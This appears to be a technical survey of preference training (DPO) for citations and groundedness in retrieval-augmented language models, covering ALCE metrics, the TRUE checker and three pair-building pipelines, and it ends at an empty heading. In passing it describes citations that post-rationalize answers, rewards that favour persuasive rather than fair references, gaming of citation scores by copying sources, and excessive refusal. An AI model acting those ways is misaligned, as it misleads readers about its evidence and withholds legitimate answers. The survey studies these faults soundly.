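# Preference optimization for citation and groundedness in retrieval-augmented language models

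## Cited answers, attribution scores and preference training

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches for documents and adds them to a language model's input, and the model uses them to answer a question. In many RAG systems, the model also follows a statement with a marker pointing to the document behind it, so that readers can check the claim without researching it from scratch. However, the model may cite a document that does not support the statement, or assert something that appears in none of the documents, and either error looks the same on screen as a correct citation.

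Preference optimization can train a model to make fewer such mistakes. A developer collects preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same input, and a judge marks the better one "chosen" and the worse one "rejected". Training then makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. The judge can be a person, but in work on citations since 2024 it is usually another model. The usual training method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which was introduced in 2023.

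### What can be right or wrong with a cited answer

Suppose a user asks who built the Eiffel Tower and when, and how tall it is. The search step returns three short documents:

- Document A: "Gustave Eiffel's company finished the Eiffel Tower in March 1889, in time for the World's Fair in Paris."
- Document B, from 2019: "The Eiffel Tower is 324 metres tall."
- Document C: "The Eiffel Tower stands on the Champ de Mars. Workers repaint it about every seven years."

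A good response would be "Gustave Eiffel's company finished the Eiffel Tower in March 1889 (A). The tower is 324 metres tall (B)." Real systems usually print bracketed numbers instead of letters.

Both citations here are correct, which means only that the cited document supports the statement. *Improving Attributed Text Generation of Large Language Models via Preference Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives an everyday version of this test, in which a reader should be able to put "According to document B" in front of the sentence and agree with the result. A response as a whole is grounded if everything it asserts can be derived from the supplied documents, whichever of them it cites. Correct citation and groundedness usually go together, but a response can have one without the other. As some variations on the example show, it can also have both and be false, or lack both and be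 true.

| Statement | Citation correct | Grounded | Follows the documents over memory | True today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel's company finished the tower in March 1889 (A) | yes | yes | no conflict | yes |
| Workers repaint the tower about every seven years (B) | no | yes | no conflict | yes |
| The tower is 324 metres tall (B) | yes | yes | yes | no |
| The tower is 330 metres tall (B) | no | no | no | yes |

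The last two rows depend on an antenna added to the tower in 2022, which raised its height to 330 metres. A model trained on recent text may well have the new figure stored in its weights. Researchers call such stored information parametric knowledge, and they use "context faithfulness" to mean following the supplied documents even where they contradict that knowledge. Here context faithfulness produces an outdated answer, but with a newer document and an older model it would produce the better one. Whether a developer wants it depends on the use. In *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, Song, Sim and colleagues (2024) train models to rely completely on the documents, but grant that in many applications the model is expected to use its own knowledge as well. They also use "grounded" more strictly than the table does, requiring a response to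 answer correctly and follow from the documents it cites, so the misplaced citation in the second row would count against it.

Supported claims can be false outside this example too. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model, to back its answers with quotations from web pages. On questions from everyday searches, human raters found its best responses both plausible and supported 80% of the time. The training did not make the model more truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around popular misconceptions, because a document about a fictional world can support a sentence as well as an encyclopedia can. WebGPT, a slightly earlier OpenAI system, once relied on an unreliable page to answer that a person can make a wish come true by the power of thought.

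Another property of a citation, which the text does not show, is whether the model used the document it cites. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) calls this citation faithfulness and sets three conditions: the cited document must be among those retrieved, it must support the statement, and it must have had a causal effect on the statement. For example, a model that already has "Berlin" in its weights can name the capital of Germany first and then look for a document that agrees, which the paper calls post-rationalization. If the document it picks gives Berlin as the capital, the citation is correct even though the model did not rely on it. The model can also cite the wrong document, such as one that praises Berlin's night life, simply because the word "Berlin" occurs there.

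The researchers looked for it in Command-R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to produce grounded answers. The model first answered each question from five documents, with citations. The researchers then took a short phrase that it had cited (two to four tokens on average, such as "Emperor penguin"), appended it to another document without any factual context, and ran the question again. When the altered document was chosen at random, the model cited it for the phrase in 116 of 936 cases, or 12%. The share was 57% for documents the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else.

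Those figures are good evidence that matching words influenced how this model placed its citations. But the test deliberately provoked the behavior, so the figures don't measure the share of ordinary citations that are post-rationalized. The test also assumes that the extra phrase doesn't change how the model reaches its answer, which Wallat and colleagues point out they did not verify. Training on better-cited responses does not necessarily prevent post-rationalization. Menick and colleagues noted that their objective rewards agreement between answer and evidence but is not designed to guarantee that the evidence is the reason for the answer.

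### Citation recall, citation precision and F1

Most experiments on preference training for citations report scores from the ALCE benchmark. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) introduced ALCE in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* to replace human raters with an automatic procedure. It measures citation correctness but does not measure truth or citation faithfulness.

The procedure splits a response into statements, normally one per sentence. An attribution checker, a model that predicts whether a text supports a statement, then compares each statement with the passages it cites. ALCE's checker is TRUE, a version of the 11-billion-parameter language model T5 fine-tuned on six datasets, most of them for natural language inference or fact verification. Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one text (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis).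 TRUE takes the cited passages as the premise and the statement as the hypothesis, and outputs 1 if the premise entails the hypothesis.

The checker's name could wrongly suggest that it tests whether claims are true in the real world. The name comes from *TRUE* (Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022), which compared twelve ways of detecting inconsistency between a text and its source, and is a homage to an older benchmark called GLUE. The study deliberately assessed only whether a claim agrees with its source. If source B wrongly gives a tower's height as 324 metres, the checker would therefore pass "The tower is 324 metres tall (B)" and fail the same sentence with the true figure.

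In the definitions below, φ(premise, hypothesis) is the checker's output, $s$ is a statement and $C$ is the set of passages that $s$ cites.

A statement's citation recall is 1 if the statement has at least one citation and φ(all of $C$ joined together, $s$) = 1, and 0 otherwise. A response's citation recall is the average over its statements.

Citation precision belongs to each single citation $c$. The citation is irrelevant if $c$ alone does not support the statement and the remaining citations still support it without $c$:

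$$\varphi(c, s) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \varphi(C \setminus \{c\},\, s) = 1.$$

A citation scores 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. The precision of a response is the average score of its citations.

Later papers often fold the two into one number, citation F1. *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) gives it as the harmonic mean of the two scores:

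$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

A longer and worse answer to the Eiffel Tower question shows how the scores come about.

| Statement | Cites | Recall | Precision of each citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gustave Eiffel's company finished the tower in March 1889. | A, C | 1 | A: 1, C: 0 |
| The tower is 324 metres tall and stands on the Champ de Mars. | B, C | 1 | B: 1, C: 1 |
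| Workers repaint the tower about every seven years. | B | 0 | B: 0 |
| The tower remained the tallest structure in the world until 1930. | nothing | 0 | none |

Document A fully supports the opening statement by itself. Document C is irrelevant because it does not support the statement and removing it leaves the statement fully supported. The statement about height and place needs both its citations because neither document is enough alone. The repainting sentence cites the wrong document, and the sentence about 1930, although true, cites none. Two of the four statements are therefore supported by their citations, so recall is 0.5. Three of the five citations score 1, so precision is 0.6. F1 is 2 × 0.6 × 0.5 / 1.1, or about 0.545.

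Removing the unnecessary citation of C raises precision to 0.75 and leaves recall unchanged. Changing the repainting sentence's citation to C raises recall to 0.75 and precision to 0.8. Deleting the last two sentences raises recall to 1 and precision to 0.75, which gives the highest F1 of the three repairs, 0.857, but the least informative answer. Training on citation scores alone therefore doesn't reward a repair for keeping more information.

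Gao and colleagues anticipated this, so they also measured fluency and correctness (agreement with known answers). They tried two ways of cheating on ASQA, one of the benchmark's datasets. A system that returned the top search result word for word and cited it scored 99.4 out of 100 on both citation measures, but its fluency score was 20.8, compared with 66.6 for ChatGPT. A system that returned only the first two sentences of that result stayed fluent and scored 98.7 on both citation measures, but its responses contained only 18.9% of the expected short answers, compared with 40.4% for ChatGPT.

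The precision rule is known to reject some useful citations. Suppose the opening statement cited both A and a second document that contained only the date of completion. The rule would count the second citation as irrelevant, because that document alone would not support the whole sentence and A would support it without help. Most readers, though, would be glad of a second source for the date. Human annotators can label support as partial but TRUE cannot, which is probably why the automatic scores agree with human judgments less well on precision than on recall. Treating human labels as correct, Gao and colleagues found the automatic judgment right in 85.1% of cases for recall and 77.6% for precision. These errors matter more when the same checker has also labelled the training data.

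### The questions behind the scores

Four sets of questions recur throughout the literature. The first three make up ALCE, with up to 1,000 questions from each.

- ASQA consists of ambiguous factual questions that need several short answers, such as when the United States broke away from England (it declared independence in 1776, and the peace treaty followed in 1783).
- QAMPARI consists of questions whose answer is a list, for instance the films in which Gong Li appears, with 13 correct items on average.
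- ELI5 consists of how, why and what questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", which call for a paragraph of explanation.
- ExpertQA consists of questions from many specialist fields, with answers that experts annotated.

Researchers, including Song and colleagues, often use ExpertQA to test whether training generalizes to unfamiliar material. But Li and colleagues included 906 ExpertQA examples in their training data. A score on ExpertQA is evidence of generalization only if the model was not trained on it.

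The search step limits how much any model can achieve on these sets. Song and colleagues call a question answerable if the supplied documents support at least one correct answer, and they count a refusal as the right response to all other questions. ALCE's correctness measure instead compares the response with the known answers whether or not the documents contain them, so a model can earn credit from parametric knowledge. In the original experiments on ELI5, ChatGPT covered 18.6% of the expected claims without any documents and 12.0% with five passages to read, but the answers written without documents were harder to support with citations. When the researchers attached citations to those answers afterwards, citation recall was 15.5, compared with 51.1 for the model that wrote from the passages.

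The next table shows the baseline that training has to improve on. The four models, all from 2023, were given instructions, two worked examples and five passages, but had no training for the task. Each cell shows citation recall and then citation precision, as Gao and colleagues measured them.

| Model | ASQA | QAMPARI | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 73.6 / 72.5 | 20.5 / 20.9 | 51.1 / 50.0 |
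| GPT-4 | 68.5 / 75.6 | 25.9 / 27.0 | 44.0 / 50.1 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 70B | 62.9 / 61.3 | 15.1 / 15.6 | 38.3 / 37.9 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 13B | 38.4 / 39.4 | 9.6 / 9.7 | 17.3 / 15.8 |

The 13-billion-parameter model performs far worse than the others, and it is close to the size most researchers go on to train. Large gains are easier to get from a weak model than from a stronger one.

ALCE remained difficult for somewhat newer models. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports a recall of 61.4 and a precision of 58.1 for Llama-3.1-70B, again with prompting alone. The same paper tests a small add-on to the 8-billion-parameter model Granite 3.2 that inserts citations into a response another model has already written. On Llama's responses, the add-on reached a recall of 54.8 and a precision of 65.9. The F1 scores are nearly equal, at 59.7 for prompted Llama and 59.8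 for the add-on, but the add-on leaves more statements unsupported, while prompted Llama adds more useless citations.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Training starts from a model that assigns a probability to every possible response. Let $x$ be the input, including the question, the documents and any instructions, and let $y$ be a response. Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ generates $y$ given $x$. The model generates one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the logarithm of this probability is the sum of the log probabilities of the tokens in $y$, each conditioned on $x$ and the tokens before it.

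Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) shows the model good responses and adjusts $\theta$ to make them more probable. For each example it minimizes

$$-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Menick and colleagues began training GopherCite by fine-tuning for just 60 steps on only the sampled responses that raters had marked as both plausible and supported. Afterwards, the largest model produced exact quotations about 75% of the time on new questions.

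SFT data contains no examples of mistakes. Suppose the sentence "Workers repaint the tower about every seven years" should cite C. SFT raises the probability of "C" at that position, and "B" becomes less probable only because the probabilities must add up to one. A preference pair marks "B" as a mistake, because the chosen response ends in C, the rejected one ends in B, and the two are otherwise identical.

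### How DPO turns pairs into a training objective

Before DPO, training a language model on pairs of responses took two stages. Developers first trained a reward model, which gives each response a score, to predict which of two responses people would prefer. They then used reinforcement learning to make the language model write responses with high scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the language model can be trained towards the same goal directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

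Their derivation starts from the objective of the reinforcement learning stage. Let $r(x,y)$ be the reward for a response and let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it stood before preference training, normally after SFT. The aim is a model $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right].$$

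The first term rewards good responses. The second, averaged over the model's own responses, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model has moved from the reference model. It acts as a penalty weighted by β. Without this penalty, the model could drift towards odd text that scores well but for which the reward is no longer a reliable guide.

For any reward there is an exact formula for the best model. Define

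$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Substituting this into the objective turns it into

$$-\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The second term does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence in the first term is never negative and equals zero only when the two models are identical, so the maximum is at $\pi = \pi^*$. The best model's probabilities are the reference model's probabilities, each multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward and divided by $Z(x)$ so that they add up to one.

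$Z$ is easy to compute when there are only two possible responses. Suppose the reference model gives each a probability of one half, and their rewards are 1 and 0. With β = 1, $Z$ is 1.859 and the best model writes the better response 73% of the time. With β = 0.1, the penalty is small relative to the reward, and the best model writes the better response 99.995% of the time. For real text, $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response the model could write, so it is infeasible to compute exactly.

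DPO gets around this by reading the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Next comes an assumption about how preferences arise. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, the probability that a judge prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their rewards. It equals $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Subtracting one reward from the other gives

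$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \beta \log Z(x).$$

The two $Z(x)$ terms cancel because $Z$ depends on the input and not on the response, and both responses answer the same input.

In RAG, the retrieved documents are part of the input, so two responses to the same question under different sets of documents would have different values of $Z$, which would not cancel. Some methods do generate the rejected response from a different set. *PA-RAG* (Wu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) deletes some of the useful documents, has the model write an incomplete answer from the rest, and then renumbers its citations to match the full set. The incomplete answer can then be paired with the complete one under a single input, which is all the cancellation requires. Where a response came from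 still affects how much the model learns from it.

DPO now replaces the ideal model $\pi^*$ with the model in training. Write $\rho(y)$ for the log-ratio of a response, which tells how much more or less probable the response has become since training began:

$$\rho(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Asking the model to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible then yields the DPO loss for one pair:

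$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big( \beta\, [\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)] \big).$$

The penalty no longer appears explicitly, but *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that it remains implicitly, through the reference model in each log-ratio.

Suppose that after some training the chosen response has a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected response one of −3, with β = 0.1. The chosen response is then about 7.4 times as probable as under the reference model, and the rejected one about a twentieth as probable. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5, and the loss is −log σ(0.5) ≈ −log 0.622 ≈ 0.474. At the start of training, both log-ratios were zero and the loss was log 2, about 0.693. If the model had moved the wrong way, with the two log-ratios swapped, the loss would be about 0.974.

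Rafailov and colleagues show that each pair's effect on the parameters is weighted by σ of the negated margin, which is 0.378 in the example, 0.5 at the start of training and 0.622 in the case that went wrong. The better the model already ranks a pair, the less influence that pair has. When the researchers left this weighting out, the model could degenerate.

The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. Values of −1 and −6 give the same margin of 0.5 and the same loss as +2 and −3, although with the first pair the chosen response has become less probable. DPO therefore teaches a model to rank one response above another, which is a weaker demand than teaching it to write the better one. The Bradley–Terry assumption also fits citation data loosely, because it describes a judge who sometimes prefers the worse response, whereas an attribution checker returns the same verdict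 every time. Li and colleagues warn that DPO can overfit to such deterministic preferences, a weakness that some later losses address. Rafailov and colleagues originally tested DPO on sentiment, summarization and dialogue, but not on citations, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

### From human raters to automatic pairs

Researchers were using preferences to improve cited answers before DPO. For *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) had a version of GPT-3 browse the web and collected about 21,500 human comparisons between answers with references. They reasoned that people can judge whether a source supports a claim far more easily and consistently than whether the claim is true, but warned that this rewards a model for picking references that raters will find convincing, even if they don't represent the evidence fairly. GopherCite followed in 2022 with 33,242 rated pairs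 of responses. Both projects trained a reward model on people's choices, and paying people to read evidence was a large part of the work. In 2023, ALCE introduced an automatic way to check citations and DPO introduced a simpler way to learn from pairs. Researchers began combining them in 2024. In March of that year, Li and colleagues produced 95,263 preference pairs without human labelling. They describe their work as the first to apply preference learning to attribution, which overlooks GopherCite, but their method was new in synthesizing the pairs and in doing without a reward model. Song and colleagues followed with 19,000 pairs and Wu and colleagues with 48,700, both using software for most of the judging that people had done for WebGPT and GopherCite.

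## Building preference pairs by writing and correcting responses

DPO learns from the difference between two responses, so a developer who wants better citations needs pairs in which one response has a known flaw and the other does not. Early automatic pipelines made these pairs by having language models write or correct text. In APO (Automatic Preference Optimization), Li and colleagues instruct a model to write bad sentences. For PA-RAG, Wu and colleagues hide documents or add useless ones until a small model answers badly, and they use a program to repair its citations. For Trust-Align, Song and colleagues collect a small model's mistakes on difficult sets of documents and pair them with answers written with GPT-4's help.

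### One question and nine mistakes

The earlier Eiffel Tower question illustrates all the mistakes these pipelines are meant to correct. Document A gives the builder and the date, B gives the height, and C gives the location and the repainting schedule. In every row of the table except the last, the chosen response is "Gustave Eiffel's company finished the Eiffel Tower in March 1889 (A). The tower is 324 metres tall (B)."

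| Mistake | Rejected response | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Gustave Eiffel's company finished the tower in March 1889 with a crew of 300 (A). The tower is 324 metres tall (B). | APO |
| Mistaken synthesis | Gustave Eiffel's company finished the tower in March 1889 and repaints it about every seven years (A, C). The tower is 324 metres tall (B). | APO |
| Omission | Gustave Eiffel's company finished the tower (A). The tower is 324 metres tall (B). | all three |
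| Irrelevant support | The tower stands on the Champ de Mars, and workers repaint it about every seven years (C). | APO |
| Distraction, after the pipeline adds a document D about Blackpool Tower | Gustave Eiffel's company finished the tower in March 1889 (A). The tower is 158 metres tall (D). | PA-RAG |
| Improper citation | Gustave Eiffel's company finished the tower in March 1889 (B). The tower is 324 metres tall (B). | PA-RAG, Trust-Align |
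| Overcitation | Gustave Eiffel's company finished the tower in March 1889 (A, C). The tower is 324 metres tall (B). | PA-RAG, Trust-Align |
| Excessive refusal | I couldn't find an answer in the search results. | Trust-Align |
| Over-responsiveness, when the model receives only document C and should refuse | Gustave Eiffel's company finished the tower in March 1889 (C). The tower is 324 metres tall (C). | Trust-Align |

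Only some of these mistakes lower a citation score. The omission and the irrelevant answer both have perfect citation recall and precision, so an attribution checker would pass them. A pipeline can label them as worse only if it has a list of expected answers or introduced the mistake deliberately.

### APO: mistakes written to order

Li and colleagues first fine-tune Llama-2-13B on 6,330 cited answers from existing datasets to teach it the format. This model is the generator, and it writes both the good and the bad sentences. For each of about 27,000 questions and requests from seven public collections, it receives Wikipedia documents and writes a cited response. A critic then labels each document as relevant to the question or not, and each citation as supporting its statement or not. The critic is Self-RAG, a 7-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained to make such judgments.

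From here the pipeline works on one statement at a time. It keeps a statement only if the critic found all the documents it cites relevant. The generator then writes new candidates for that place in the response:

- If the citations support the statement, the pipeline adds any other documents that support it, and the generator writes a good sentence from this set. It also writes one bad sentence from irrelevant documents, and another from the good set under an instruction to make a particular error. This yields two pairs.
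- If the citations do not support the statement, the generator writes a good sentence from the cited documents and a bad one from the remaining documents, again under an error instruction. This yields one pair.

Under the fabrication prompt, the model must ignore the evidence but stay relevant to the response so far. Under the synthesis prompt, it must pick out the entities and relationships in the documents and mix them up. The omission prompt includes two examples, one of which reduces the ingredients of a peanut butter and jelly sandwich to peanut butter and bread. All three prompts include the good sentence, so the bad sentence is a rewrite of it.

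The result is 95,263 pairs of single sentences. Both sentences in a pair continue the same unfinished response, so the pair shows exactly where the answer goes wrong. A model trained on pairs of whole responses has to infer this.

The weak point is that the algorithm labels each sentence by the instruction given to the generator. It stores both sentences without using the critic to check that the good one is supported and the bad one is not. A model that still needs training in groundedness will sometimes fabricate when told to be accurate, and the resulting pair teaches nothing useful. In the pairs for irrelevant support, the generator writes the bad sentence from irrelevant documents, but the algorithm stores it with the original ones. The sentence is labeled as supported but unhelpful, yet the stored input is unlikely to support it, so this is probably another fabrication pair.

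### PA-RAG: hidden documents, noise and repaired citations

Wu and colleagues take questions with known short answers from the training sets of ASQA, WebQuestions and Natural Questions. For each question, they retrieve 100 documents and keep those that contain a short answer. From these, they select up to five that together contain all the short answers. ChatGPT-3.5 then writes a cited response, with the short answers included in its prompt as hints.

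Even with this help, ChatGPT's citations were not good enough, so Wu and colleagues added a procedure they call citation rewrite. It uses TRUE, the checker from the ALCE benchmark, in three steps:

1. Verify: TRUE checks whether the cited documents together support the claim.
2. Search: if they do not, the program goes through all possible sets of the supplied documents, looking for one that does.
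3. Prune: once a set passes, the program tests its documents one by one and removes any that are irrelevant to the claim.

Suppose the input has five documents, and a model writes "The tower is 324 metres tall and stands on the Champ de Mars" and cites only B. TRUE rejects the citation because B does not give the location. Of the 31 possible sets of documents, {B, C} is one that passes. If the search reached {A, B, C} first, pruning would remove A.

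The search is practical at this scale, but the number of sets roughly doubles with each additional document, reaching 511 with nine. The checker also has up to 31 chances to approve a set by mistake, compared with one in a simple check.

The pipeline keeps a response only if it contains every short answer and all its citations pass. These 58,858 responses are used for SFT. Responses made in the same way are the chosen responses in two of the three groups of preference pairs.

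**Informativeness (11,788 pairs).** The input contains only useful documents, and the chosen response comes from ChatGPT. To get the rejected response, the pipeline hides some of the documents from a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and keeps the model's response only if it is missing a short answer.

For each of the 13,399 robustness pairs, the pipeline adds four useless documents to the input. Two are about the question's topic but lack the answer, and two come from searches for other questions. The chosen response is the one ChatGPT wrote without the added documents, with its citations renumbered. The rejected response is an incomplete answer that Llama-2-7B wrote with them included.

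**Citation quality (22,525 pairs).** Llama-2-7B, now trained on the other two groups, writes a response that contains all the short answers. Citation rewrite then finds and corrects the faulty citations in that response. The input for each pair includes the response up to the faulty citation. The chosen continuation is the corrected citation, and the rejected one is the original.

These counts add up to 47,712, about a thousand fewer than the total of 48,700 that the paper gives.

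The group names describe their contents only roughly. Natural Questions supplies 88% of the informativeness pairs, and its rejected responses contain on average only 9% of the expected short answers. Most of these pairs therefore contrast an answer with no answer, rather than a complete answer with a partial one as intended. The ASQA pairs come closer to the intended contrast, since their rejected responses contain 38% of the answers. The informativeness pairs also train citation, because the chosen responses score 100 on citation recall and precision while the rejected ones score between 70 and 78. The citation pairs are the only group in which the chosen and rejected responses differ in just one respect.

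### Trust-Align: a small model's mistakes, ranked by severity

Song and colleagues begin with about 10,000 training questions from ASQA, QAMPARI and ELI5. To find the ones that need documents, they group the questions into clusters and have the model Mixtral-8x7B rate each cluster from 1 to 7 for how hard its questions are to answer without further information. They then take questions mainly from clusters rated 4 or higher.

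For each question they retrieve 100 documents and use TRUE to record which parts of the known answer each document supports. They add this check because matching words can mislead. For example, one question asks how many state parks Virginia has, and the expected answer is 38. A search for "38" would wrongly match a retrieved document that mentions 38 miles of the Appalachian Trail.

The researchers then recombine the documents so that the same question appears with sets that support all of its answer, sets that support part of it, and sets of similar-looking documents that support none of it. This produces 69,503 combinations of a question and a document set.

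GPT-4 helps write the chosen responses. It receives the question and the claims that the documents support, joins the claims into a readable answer, and tags each claim with its number. A program then chooses the citations, replacing the tags in each sentence with a small set of documents that covers the sentence's claims. QAMPARI answers are already lists, so they need no rewriting. If the documents support none of the answer, the chosen response is a fixed one-sentence apology.

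The chosen responses can be only as complete as the list of claims. For ELI5, the pipeline reduces each known answer to three claims, which can lose information. In one case, the original answer explains why burns blister, adds that blisters protect the skin underneath, and warns readers not to pop them. The extracted claims omit the protection and the warning. Song and colleagues suspect that such losses are one reason their models trail GPT-4 on ELI5.

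For the rejected responses, the researchers fine-tune Llama-2-7B on the source datasets and have it answer all 69,503 combinations. It makes no detectable error in 28,518 cases. In the other 40,985 cases it answers an unanswerable question (13,067), refuses an answerable one (8,786), or gives an answer with faulty content or citations (19,132). A severity score then ranks these responses:

$$e = 0.50\,R + 0.50\,O + 0.34\,(1-p) + 0.26\,(1-r) + 0.40\,(1-a).$$

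Here $R$ is 1 if the model refused an answerable question, $O$ is 1 if it answered an unanswerable one, and each is 0 otherwise. The response's citation precision is $p$, its citation recall is $r$, and $a$ is the share of the supported claims that the response contains.

Suppose the model answers the Eiffel Tower question with "Gustave Eiffel's company finished the tower in March 1889 (A, C). It is one of the tallest structures in Paris." The documents support three expected claims (builder, date and height), and the response contains two of them, so $a$ = 2/3. One of its two statements has support, so $r$ = 0.5. One of its two citations is irrelevant, so $p$ = 0.5. Its severity is

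$$0.34 \times 0.5 + 0.26 \times 0.5 + 0.40 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.43.$$

A refusal to answer the same question would score 0.50 and rank as the worse mistake.

The weights 0.34, 0.26 and 0.40 equal the shares of overcitation, improper citation and inaccurate content among the errors that Llama-2-7B made in these answers. They therefore reflect how common each error is, not how much it harms a reader. The score is also of little use for unanswerable questions. The published counts assign over-responsive answers no other error type, which suggests that all 13,067 score exactly 0.50 and that their ranking is arbitrary. Song and colleagues keep the top half of each group, answerable and unanswerable, which leaves about 19,000 pairs.

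### Leaving out one kind of pair

All three pipelines assume that a preference pair about a mistake teaches the model to avoid it. Song and colleagues tested this by removing one group of errors at a time from the training data and retraining Llama-2-7B. They report Trust-Score on ASQA, which averages answer correctness (counting only facts that the documents contain), the ability to refuse the right questions, and citation F1.

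| Training pairs | Questions answered | Answer correctness | Refusals | Citation F1 | Trust-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 65.30% | 52.48 | 66.12 | 83.94 | 67.51 |
| Without answer errors | 77.74% | 53.29 | 63.70 | 81.20 | 66.06 |
| Without citation errors | 77.32% | 52.55 | 63.88 | 81.51 | 65.98 |
| Without refusal errors | 79.11% | 53.55 | 63.33 | 81.85 | 66.24 |
| Without any of the samples added to provoke errors | 79.43% | 53.54 | 63.33 | 81.15 | 66.01 |

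Removing one group lowers Trust-Score by 1.45, 1.53 or 1.27 points, and Song and colleagues conclude that each type of error is important. But if each group corrected its own mistake, removing each one would lower a different metric, and the three reduced versions have almost the same scores. Removing the answer errors raised answer correctness on ASQA, QAMPARI and ELI5, and lowered the citation score on all three more than removing the citation errors did.

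As evidence that the refusal errors have an effect, the paper cites a 2.79-point drop in the ASQA refusal score when they are removed. But removing the answer errors lowered that score by 2.42 points, and on ELI5 the refusal score rose slightly without the refusal errors. The bottom row, where all the added samples are removed, is hardest to reconcile with targeted effects. Three independent effects would add up to a loss of about 4.25 points, but the loss was only 1.50, about as much as from removing one group.

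Overlap between error types may be part of the explanation. The 19,132 answers with faulty content or citations contain 37,031 such errors, almost two each on average, so removing responses with bad citations would also remove many with bad content. Overlap cannot explain the refusal results, since refusal errors do not overlap with the others.

The amount of data is another possible cause. Song and colleagues do not report replacing the removed pairs, so the reduced versions presumably trained on fewer examples. But training on fewer examples does not necessarily lower scores. When the researchers kept only the most severe 25% of errors instead of 50%, Llama-2-7B scored 67.77 on ASQA, slightly above the standard version.

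Differences of 1.3 to 1.5 points could also be partly due to chance, because the paper reports only one result per version and no spread across repeated runs. The experiment shows that the full mixture did somewhat better than the reduced ones, but not that the effects were targeted. A better test would replace the removed pairs with an equal number of others and repeat the training several times. Only a more drastic change had a clear and specific effect. When the training data contained no unanswerable questions, the model never refused to answer.

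Li and colleagues found that Llama-2-13B, when trained on all of APO's preference pairs, reached a citation F1 of 71.2 on ASQA and included 40.5% of the expected short answers.

| Pairs removed from APO | Short answers included | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5 | 71.2 |
| Fabrication | 40.4 | 67.3 |
| Mistaken synthesis | 40.2 | 71.2 |
| Omission | 39.1 | 70.4 |

Removing fabrication pairs mainly hurts citations, and removing omission pairs mainly hurts completeness, as we would expect if each type of pair mainly corrected its own kind of error. (The paper's ablation table lists the scores from before preference training under "Our Method", which makes every removal look like an improvement. The top row here uses the fully trained model's scores instead.) However, completeness drops by only 1.4 points, and Li and colleagues do not say how many pairs of each type they removed or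 whether they replaced them. If fabrication pairs were the most numerous, their larger effect might come from their number. Li and colleagues also did not test removing the irrelevant-support pairs.

The synthesis pairs made no difference to citation F1. Li and colleagues say that human evaluation shows a benefit, but they evaluated only the finished model, so their results can't show what these pairs contributed. In the 50 responses they examined, all of which the checker had flagged as faulty, 6.5% of the errors were mixed-up facts and 48.4% were fabrications, so synthesis pairs may address a rare problem.

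Some of the fabrications occurred when a document broke off mid-sentence. One document ended by saying that the Rams, an American football team, played their first home game in St. Louis "against the", and the model named the Chicago Bears as the opponent.

PA-RAG provides the clearest sign of targeted effects. Wu and colleagues added groups of pairs one after another instead of removing them. These are the results for Llama-2-7B on ASQA.

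| Training | Short answers included | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 37.98 | 75.69 | 70.17 |
| + informativeness pairs | 43.95 | 77.68 | 68.32 |
| + robustness pairs | 46.37 | 75.25 | 71.58 |
| + citation pairs | 46.16 | 77.66 | 76.82 |

The informativeness pairs increased the share of correct answers by six points, while citation precision fell slightly. The citation pairs raised precision by more than five points and barely changed the share of correct answers. On Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B, the citation pairs also improved precision on ASQA (by 2.2 and 5.3 points) and changed the share of correct answers by about one point or less.

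Ideally, pairs that differ only in their citations would have this effect. But Wu and colleagues also trained on them with a tenth of the learning rate they used for the other groups, and a lower learning rate by itself disturbs other abilities less. They also used TRUE both to correct the citations in these pairs and to score the results, so the gain in precision may partly reflect TRUE's biases.

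### When the source gives away the label

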